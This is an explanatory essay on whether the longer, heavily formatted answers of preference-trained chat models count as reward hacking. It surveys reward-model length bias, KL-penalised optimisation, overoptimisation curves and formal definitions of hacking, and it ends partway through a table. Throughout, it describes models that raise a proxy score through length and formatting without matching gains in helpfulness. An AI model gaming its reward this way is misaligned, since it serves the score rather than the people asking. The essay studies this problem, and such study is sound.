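# Longer and more formatted answers from aligned models: reward hacking or real helpfulness?

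## How models are trained on preferences, and what counts as reward hacking

Chat models get much of their style from preference training, in which people, or language models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that won. Models trained this way tend to write longer answers with more headings, lists and bold text, and these answers also score higher. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean. The answers may be better, or the model may have learned to exploit a weakness in the scoring, so that the score rises but the person who asked gets no more help. This is called reward hacking. Which explanation is right may also depend on what that person wanted. To make progress, we need to know how the training works and have a definition of reward hacking precise enough to apply to a long answer. Several definitions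 exist, and the cases that matter here are classified differently under each.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model is first trained to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large model at this stage completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated almanac entries. Developers next train the model on example answers until it responds to questions reliably. In the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes next, they collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer is preferred, and optimise the chat model against those predictions. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about tastes that are hard to quantify. Current models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable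 answers.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Data of this kind (a prompt, two answers, a label for the winner) is preference data. The model that developers train on it, the reward model, takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $R(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers to the choices:

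$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The reward model is trained to predict which answers win, and helpfulness is not part of that objective. Any feature that goes along with winning improves the predictions, including length if the winning answers in the data tend to be longer. The reward model can therefore end up with a length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. More data doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress that many different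 reward functions explain the same comparisons equally well, and that the comparisons alone may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one.

Training raises a score called the proxy reward. This score stands in for the true reward, which here is how much an answer helps the person who asked.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

The chat model being trained is a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. Unchecked, this would carry the policy towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the labellers ever compared. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and trained on

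$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The team gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model had its training.

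Lambert derives the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so a small bias in the reward model can have a large effect on the trained model. If the reward model gives a longer answer half a point more than a shorter one for no good reason, then at $\beta = 1$ the odds of the longer answer go up by a factor of about 1.6, which hardly anyone would notice. At $\beta = 0.1$ they go up by a factor of about 150.

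Some methods avoid reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ answers from it, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### What happens to the answers

Stiennon and colleagues limited the effect of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), but their trained models still learned to write longer summaries. The pattern has appeared many times since. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on one task. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models fine-tuned to individual users' preferences wrote substantially longer responses, and length predicted preference. Preference may also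 affect length, because people may talk longer with a model they like, so the paper's analysis concentrates on the length of the first reply.

The same bias appears in the comparisons themselves. In the clinical cases of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found a length bias in its preference data before filtering. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises earlier findings that human raters and reward models both favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

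Lambert illustrates this with two answers to a question about improving sleep quality. An early model replies in one sentence, recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine near night, and a dark, quiet room. The modern answer has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list of things to do tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits with a short reason for each, a one-line rule for anyone in a hurry, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Some of the added text is new information rather than padding, since morning light and a fixed wake time are relevant advice that the short answer left out. The dispute is hard to settle in large part because the extra content and extra formatting arrived together.

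Preference training doesn't always make answers longer, though. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compared twelve training methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a rival's. DPO raised an instruction-tuned model's win rate from 37.6% to 54.0% while shortening its average answer from 580 to 533 tokens. When training started from a weaker, wordier model, ten of the twelve methods shortened the answers. Since scores can rise without extra length, growth in length needs an explanation.

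### A peak and a decline

An invented example makes the definitions easier to compare. A person asks a question to which five facts are relevant. The facts are worth 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 to the reader, and the effort of reading each one subtracts 1.5. The answer gives the most valuable facts first. The scorer counts the value of the facts but not the effort of reading them.

| Facts in the answer | Value (what the scorer sees) | Reading cost | Net value to the reader |
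|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The scorer gives five facts the highest score, but three would have been best for the reader. Every fact in the table is true and relevant, so none of them is padding.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of overshoot in actual training. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, the team trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then they optimised a policy against each proxy while keeping track of the gold score. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from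 the starting policy, and the starting score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). The constants depend on the method and on the reward model, and the decline gets gentler as the proxy reward model gets larger. The best-of-n curve also passed a real test: the team settled on it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

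From these formulas, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. If the curves hold that far out, the policy is past its peak but still better than the model it started from over a wide range of distances, and the five-fact answer falls in that range.

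Over-optimisation means training past the point where raising the proxy reward stops raising the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as a regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. By this standard the five-fact answer is over-optimised, because going from three facts to five raises the score by 1.5 and lowers the answer's value to the reader by 1.5.

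The KL penalty decides how far along the curve training gets. Suppose the starting model in the invented example writes one fact 60% of the time, two facts 25%, three 10%, four 4% and five 1%. Putting these numbers into the formula for the best policy gives:

| Penalty weight | Average number of facts | Average score | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
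| 1 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

As the penalty weakens, length and score keep rising, while net value rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In their runs, the penalty worked like stopping training early, in that the policy followed the same curve but stopped sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Curves of this shape appear with more than one method. Stiennon and colleagues had already found with human judges that moderate optimisation improved summaries and heavier optimisation made them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. However, Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up, which uses a gold reward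 model, captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people actually want. This omission is serious for length, because if labellers themselves overrate long answers, a gold model that reproduces their preferences will too, and its scores may keep rising after extra length has stopped helping readers.

### When a proxy could lead training astray

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions instead of a stage of training. Take a set of policies. The two rewards are hackable on that set if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

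$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average rewards a policy earns under each. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Whether training would ever make that change doesn't enter into it.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, though it may rank them equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

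In the five-fact example, the move from three facts to five shows that the scorer's reward is hackable. Capping answers at three facts does not fix this if the policy can mix answers of different lengths, even though the score and the net value rank answers with one to three facts identically. A policy that always gives two facts has a score of 12 and a net value of 9.0. A policy that gives three facts three-quarters of the time and one fact otherwise has a higher average score (12.5) but a lower average net value (8.75). Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward without making any answer too long.

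This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If the set of policies allows small adjustments of probability in every direction, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For finite sets of policies, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. But a chat model in training adjusts its probabilities more or less continuously, so the finite result offers little reassurance.

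Nearly every learned reward is hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, so the definition does little to settle the dispute about long answers. It does rule out the defence that a reward model is safe to optimise without limit because its mistakes are small. But it can't show whether a particular trained model has hacked its reward. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict" and add that hackability is far from guaranteeing that any hacking will take place.

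### Worse than the starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that picks out actual failures. They impose two conditions, both relative to a base policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's own outputs. Otherwise one could "hack" a reward that was the exact opposite of the goal, which would be a silly thing to call a proxy. And the optimised policy must do worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

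$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

The threshold is the base policy's performance because a designer whose optimised policy falls below it would have done better to skip the optimisation. Mediocre output alone doesn't count as reward hacking.

They checked the definition in a language-model experiment with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy earned a true reward of 16.37. Optimisation with no penalty brought it down to 9.16, a plain case of hacking. With a well-chosen KL penalty it reached 16.81, and with a different penalty that punishes large departures more heavily, 16.94. So the same flawed proxy produced hacking or a modest improvement, depending on the restraint. (The true reward here is again a model, with the weakness already noted for the gold model.)

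Under this definition, the five-fact answer is not reward hacking. The proxy is reasonable because its correlation with net value is about 0.95 under the starting probabilities assumed above. The answer's net value of 8.0 is also higher than the 6.5 of a one-fact answer and the 7.5 average of the mixed starting policy. However, the same answer is over-optimised in Gao and colleagues' sense, and the scorer's reward is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

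Whether the five-fact answer counts as hacking also depends on the starting model and on how much effort reading takes. If the starting model had reliably given two facts, worth 9.0, the same five-fact answer would count as hacking. A poor starting model therefore makes it easier for the trained model to avoid that label. The five-fact answer would also count as hacking if the starting model gave one fact but the deduction for reading effort rose from 1.5 to 2 per fact, because one fact would then net 6 and five facts 5.5. Reading effort surely differs between users, so the same policy could be hacking for one reader and an improvement for another.

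### What a higher score leaves open

When a trained model writes more and scores higher, it is probably more informative to start by asking what happened to the true reward than by calling the change "hacking". There are three outcomes to distinguish.

The true reward may have risen along with the proxy. It would have for a reader who, like the scorer, spends no effort on reading, because the fourth and fifth facts would then be worth exactly as much to that reader as they add to the score.

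The true reward may have risen by less than the score. Going from one fact to three adds 6 points to the score but only 3 to net value. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected gain in true reward is half the gain in score. This isn't hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, and the policy hasn't passed its peak in true reward.

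Alternatively, the true reward may have stayed flat or fallen. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two ways this can happen. In the first, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. Training can then make answers longer without making them more informative or better. In the second, longer answers really were better across the range that labellers compared, but the reward model extends the rule beyond that range, where it no longer holds. They also report that optimised policies in other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

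A rising score is consistent with all three outcomes, and so is a growing word count. Even measuring the true reward accurately before and after training shows only whether the trained model fell below its starting point. In the five-fact example, it would show a gain from 6.5 to 8.0, but it would not reveal that an answer with three facts is better unless someone also tested an answer of intermediate length.

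## The case that longer answers are reward hacking

People who call longer answers reward hacking argue that scores rise mainly because the answers get longer, and that the extra length does little to help the reader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

Developers have encountered this problem in their own systems. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes automated graders that scored longer outputs above concise and possibly better ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The team tried to correct the bias in advance, but this often failed to prevent it during reinforcement learning. They therefore monitored for it throughout training and recalibrated the grader whenever the policy began lengthening its answers just to raise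 its score.

Singhal and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure how much of the gain comes from length. Their 2023 experiments used Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, so the numbers are dated, but later papers on length bias still refer to the experiments.

### How much of the gain remains at equal length

The team used three sets of preference data. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. The team also used 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack, which draws on Stack Exchange's technical forums and uses upvotes to determine the preferred answer. RLCD has 40,000 comparisons from conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with a prompt steering one of them to be worse, so nobody had to label them. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then optimised a policy against it with proximal policy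 optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
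| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To measure how much of the reward gain remains when answers are the same length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Suppose that before training, half the answers are short and score 0, and half are long and score 1. After training, every answer is long and scores 1.1. The average score has risen by 0.6, but long answers score only 0.1 higher than before, so a sixth of the gain remains at equal length. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

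On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but almost none of that gain remained among answers in the same length band. This figure is uncertain because answers more than doubled in length and few bands contained answers from both before and after training. The team therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain that remained at equal length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. Stack's share is probably higher because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length the team allowed, so there was little reward to gain by writing more. The reward for answers to technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

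The band comparison has a more basic limitation. If an answer goes from one useful fact to three, it also moves up several bands, and the method attributes the whole gain to length. The sample answers that the team printed include one longer answer that doesn't look like reward hacking and one that does. The first is to a question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and went through the other options one by one. The second is to a question about why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer is a single sentence about muscle memory. The trained model's answer has seven sentences, which bring in safety concerns and medical conditions and conclude that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

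### Rewarding nothing but length

In a further experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content altogether:

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and the score falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. The team then compared the resulting policies with the starting model using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators with OpenAI models.

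The policy trained on length alone won about as often as the one trained on the learned reward. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons and the learned-reward policy won 58%. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. So a higher win rate after training isn't good evidence that the reward model has learned what makes an answer helpful.

In the other results, length alone was not enough to win, which suggests that the judges weren't simply counting tokens. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward. The team also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. When the team trained on length without a KL penalty, answers reached 167 tokens and won 53% of the time, which is not a statistically significant improvement over the starting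 model. The results on RLCD follow the same pattern.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty matters because repetitive filler is very unlike the starting model's output and so is penalized heavily, which leaves the policy to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. If that is right, pressure towards length can make answers better in some respect, at least when something else keeps the text sensible. The experiment is strong evidence that the learned reward was shallow, but much weaker evidence that the longer answers were bad.

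### Trying to stop the growth

The team next tried to stop answers from getting longer. Some of their measures changed the reinforcement learning stage: a stronger KL penalty, a deduction for length, leaving overlong answers out of the updates, and rescaling the rewards to keep training stable. None of them kept answers at their original length. The reward always ended up lower than in standard training, and in several runs it didn't rise at all. This would be expected if most of the available reward came from length, since a policy that can't lengthen its answers would then have little left to gain.

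On WebGPT, with rescaled rewards, the average answer length fell from 230 tokens to 128. The shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons against the longer ones, so the extra hundred tokens made no detectable difference to the judges. On the other two datasets, the policies trained to limit length did worse, winning between 41% and 46% of comparisons against policies from standard training.

Other measures changed the reward model. Length balancing removes answer pairs from the data until, for each size of length difference, the longer and the shorter answer win equally often. On Stack, the policy trained with a balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, well below the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons against the standard policy, which averaged 257. This may be the strongest single result for the view that the extra length was hacking, because answers became shorter and were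 preferred more often once the incentive for length was removed.

Balancing didn't generalise, however. On RLCD, the balanced reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, and the resulting policy won only 44% of the time against standard training. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing, and the team reports no policy trained with it. Balancing can also discard a real preference for detail. Lamparth and colleagues cite later work in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

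On Stack, the team also tried a different repair, adding training pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to some other question. This trains the reward model to favor relevant answers. The resulting policy won 58% of comparisons against standard training, and its answers averaged 256 tokens. The two repaired reward models therefore gave similar improvements, although one policy's answers averaged over 100 tokens more than the other's. This makes the Stack result harder to interpret, because fixing the reward model seems to have mattered more there than shortening the answers.

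### How a small skew becomes a large one

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. That hardly looks like enough to make answers more than twice as long, but a short calculation shows how it could be. Suppose a reward model has learned this tendency and nothing else. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives the longer of two answers an advantage of

$$\ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23$$

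Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to give either answer. With the penalty weight of 0.04 from the standard runs, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300, and so gives it 99.7% of the time. With the stronger penalty of 0.12, it gives the longer answer 87% of the time. Actual training stops before it reaches this optimum, so these numbers show which answer training favors, not how often a real policy would give it.

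The reward model in this calculation exactly reproduces the labellers' 55.7% preference for longer answers. Training turns this slight majority into near-unanimity because it maximises the score instead of matching the proportions in the data. If 55.7% of people preferred the longer answer to every question, a policy that always gave it would be the best choice for most of them. Always giving the longer answer becomes a problem when 55.7% is an average over some questions that need detail and others that don't, and the reward model can't distinguish them.

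Singhal and colleagues found signs of this problem. Over several passes through the training data, they recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little about them. Where there was a large gap in either direction, the model had usually favoured the longer answer, both when it agreed with people's preferences and when it did not.

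These confident judgments have the most influence on the policy, because training shifts little probability between answers with nearly equal scores. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, length and score had an average correlation of 0.72, so roughly half the variation in score was associated with length. The reward model's accuracy was 61.5%, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers the general explanation that a reward model has to compress everything it learns into a single number, and a link between length and quality survives that compression more easily than a subtle idea such as conciseness.

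Even a weak correlation between reward and length can be enough for training to make answers longer. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of only about 0.18 in experiments with the Alpaca model, yet standard training made answers 34% longer, and their length kept increasing throughout the run.

The growth in answer length during reinforcement learning seems to come from what the reward model favours, though earlier researchers had largely dismissed it as a side effect of the algorithm, PPO. Singhal and colleagues tested whether training lengthens answers regardless of the reward by using a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training on it did not make answers longer.

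### Growth beyond the range of the data

By 2025 researchers could repeat this kind of training with much larger models and more careful labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. For science and programming questions they recruited people with relevant degrees or work experience. The preferred answers were only modestly longer than the rejected ones, by 8.7% for general questions, 10.6% for science, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for languages other than English.

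The team trained one reward model on the three English parts and another on the multilingual part. They used each to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and did the same with an older reward model for comparison. These are the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a language model grades the answers:

| Reward model used in training | Average characters | Headings per answer | Arena Hard score |
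|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,020 | 0.6 | 62.4 |
| English | 10,203 | 9.0 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 2,946 | 1.3 | 69.8 |
| Older reward model | 3,558 | 2.5 | 80.7 |

With the English reward model, answers became more than three times as long, and the same happened on two other benchmarks. On one of these, WildBench, answers averaged 13,133 characters, while the longest group of preferred answers in the training data, those to coding questions, averaged 2,285. The prompts differ, and the starting model already averaged 3,790 characters on WildBench, but the gap is still very large. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher, and pushed answers well beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. If so, this is an example of the extrapolation that Gao and colleagues described.

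The older reward model produced about three-quarters of the gain in the Arena Hard score with 18% more text, while the English one needed 238% more. On the other two benchmarks it produced 79% and 85% of the gain, again with less than a tenth of the added length. The reward models differ in more than how they score length, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on the large increase in length.

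Results from the multilingual reward model partly fit the proposed mechanism. In its training data, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones and had only slightly more list items, and the resulting policy's answers did not increase in either respect. But preferred answers had 263% more headings, and headings were the only formatting that increased on every benchmark. However, training on the English reward model multiplied headings far more, even though the English data had a smaller skew towards them.

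Wang and colleagues also measured how much length and formatting reduced the two reward models' accuracy. They used RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with one that contains a deliberate error and varies the style of each. When both answers were concise, the English reward model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had Markdown. The multilingual reward model fell from 84.7% to 78.3% and then 76.7%. The English reward model therefore did little better than chance when a short, correct answer was compared with a long, formatted, wrong one, so a policy trained on it gains nearly as much reward from length and formatting as from correctness.

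### When people preferred the shorter answer

A reward model that scores longer answers higher can be defended as accurate only when people prefer those answers too. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, collected 1,000 pairs of answers where people didn't, using public votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In each pair, the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. On this test, called Arena-StyleConflict, five publicly available reward models agreed with the voters 32.8% of the time on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%.

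The way the team selected the pairs makes scores this far below one half look worse than they are. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the longer answer in every pair. A reward model that always sided with the majority would then score zero, because the test keeps only the minority's votes. Separating bias from ordinary disagreement between people would also require scores on matching pairs in which voters chose the longer answer. The spread between the five models is more informative. All five were tested on the same votes, so disagreement among voters can't explain why one model matched those votes more than twice as often as another.

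Liu and colleagues then trained two small policies on the reward model that had done worst on this test. One policy's answers grew from 274 words to 331. An independent LLM judge's rating of their unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while its quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. In the other policy, length and verbosity rose less and quality rose slightly more. Neither run is reward hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, because quality did not fall below its starting level. The same is true of the standard runs by Singhal and colleagues, if one trusts their judges. Much of the evidence for this view suggests that the score rose far more than quality did, rather than that the answers got worse.

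Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people and models in a more controlled way in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of original and exaggerated answers, with three judgments per pair. On average across the features, a reward model preferred answers with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less of it (−0.12).

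The result for lists is different. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People who judged the same rewritten pairs favoured the structured versions about as often, so the higher figure may not mean that the models amplified the preference in their training data. These results support a charge of hacking for jargon and vagueness, and to a lesser degree for length, but hardly for lists. The length rewrites also add some information along with the padding. In the printed example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a lot of pompous wording, but also a recommended duration of 30 minutes a day.

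### Whether the judges share the bias

The main objection to this evidence is that most of the win rates come from language models, which may themselves favour long answers. Singhal and colleagues say so about their own simulated annotators, so they put more weight on their other measurements. But the objection doesn't always weaken their case. If the judges overrate length, then the 58% win rate for standard training on WebGPT probably overstates the improvement, and the shorter answers from the balanced reward model won on Stack despite the bias.

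The objection seems more serious for the length-only experiment, since judges swayed by length might have missed real improvements that only the learned reward produced. The answer lengths make this less likely. On Stack and RLCD, the two policies wrote answers of almost the same length, so a bias towards length should have helped both about equally. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the learned reward wrote answers nearly twice as long, so the bias should have helped it, but its win rate was only two points higher. The judges may still have been too crude to notice differences in quality, and only human readers could settle whether they were.

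Shen and colleagues tested a correction for length bias with human annotators. They trained a large reward model together with a small one, adding noise to the small model's inputs so that it could learn little besides length. The small model absorbed the length bias, and they then discarded it and trained the policy on the large one. With Alpaca, answers grew by 14%, compared with 34% under standard training. Human annotators gave the shorter answers a win rate of 57.5% against those from standard training, counting ties as half a win. The win rates from simulated judges were slightly higher, at 61.4% with AlpacaFarm and 59.6% with GPT-4. The human evaluation was small, and the method may have improved the reward model in ways unrelated to length.

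The paper's opening example is less convincing than these numbers. The user asks for a sentence that applies the saying "a stitch in time saves nine". The model with standard training writes a sensible sentence about fixing small car problems early. The corrected model writes a shorter one about a leaking pipe, but the saying doesn't fit grammatically. The paper presents the longer answer as the worse one, but many readers would probably prefer it.

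Singhal and colleagues concede that length can be legitimate to optimise, since longer answers may be more informative. Their concern is that training had difficulty raising the reward in any other way, so it did little to improve features unrelated to length. Their experiments support this claim much better than the broader claim that the extra text is worthless.

Wang and colleagues partly defend the long answers that they attribute to exploitation. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a plain-text music format, their English-trained model adds an introduction to the notation, a commentary on the melody, a list of software and five tips for composing. The team argues that skipping unneeded text on a screen is easier than asking a follow-up question, and that beginners would benefit most from the extra material. They add that many of their annotators, whom they hadn't selected for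 expertise, may have been beginners. However, beginners are also the least able to spot mistakes in that material. For example, the commentary describes the closing "A4" as a whole note, but it is a half note under the answer's own settings.

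## The case that longer answers are better answers

People who prefer the fuller answer may be right, because a surplus fact takes only a little effort to read, while a missing one may leave the question unanswered. In the five-fact example, the fifth fact is worth 0.5, so it belongs in the answer for anyone who spends less than 0.5 of effort on reading a fact. At an effort of 0.4 per fact, five facts have a net value of 13.5 and three have 12.8. If headings and lists help readers find the part they need, they lower the effort per fact and make longer answers worthwhile. Length and formatting would then grow together because they help the reader.

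This defence works only if judges prefer longer answers for the information in them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of that information from the effect of length.

### Length as a carrier of information

They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x)$$

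$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length.

The team measures information mass as conditional entropy, using von Neumann's formula for the entropy of a matrix. In this approach the matrix summarises how a language model represents the tokens of a text. With $\lambda_i$ for the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to one, the entropy is

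$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The entropy is high when the representations spread over many directions rather than clustering in a few. Four equal eigenvalues give an entropy of 1.39, while one of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give 0.17. Pasting the same answer three times adds words but no new directions, so the entropy stays the same.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, under various prompts. GPT-4 also judged these answers against its ordinary ones, so a win rate of 50% means no difference.

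One set of prompts varied the desirability of GPT-4's answers while keeping their entropy as close as possible to that of its ordinary answers. Some prompts asked GPT-4 to be biased, self-contradictory, illogical or toxic, or to write at length about broad, unrelated details. All of these answers won far less than half the time, while prompts asking for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate above 50%. The team also pasted three copies of each ordinary answer together, and the tripled version lost to the original.

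Another pair of prompts varied information mass. Answers limited to the most important points won 16.0% of comparisons, while answers that covered all relevant aspects thoroughly won 65.8%.

The tripled answers are probably the best evidence that length matters mainly because of the information it adds. A judge that rewarded word count would have preferred both the tripled and the rambling answers. Instead, extra text helped when it added relevant material.

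The team then had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within five length ranges. It compared these answers with the ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words and had an entropy of 0.569.

| Range (words) | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate over ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
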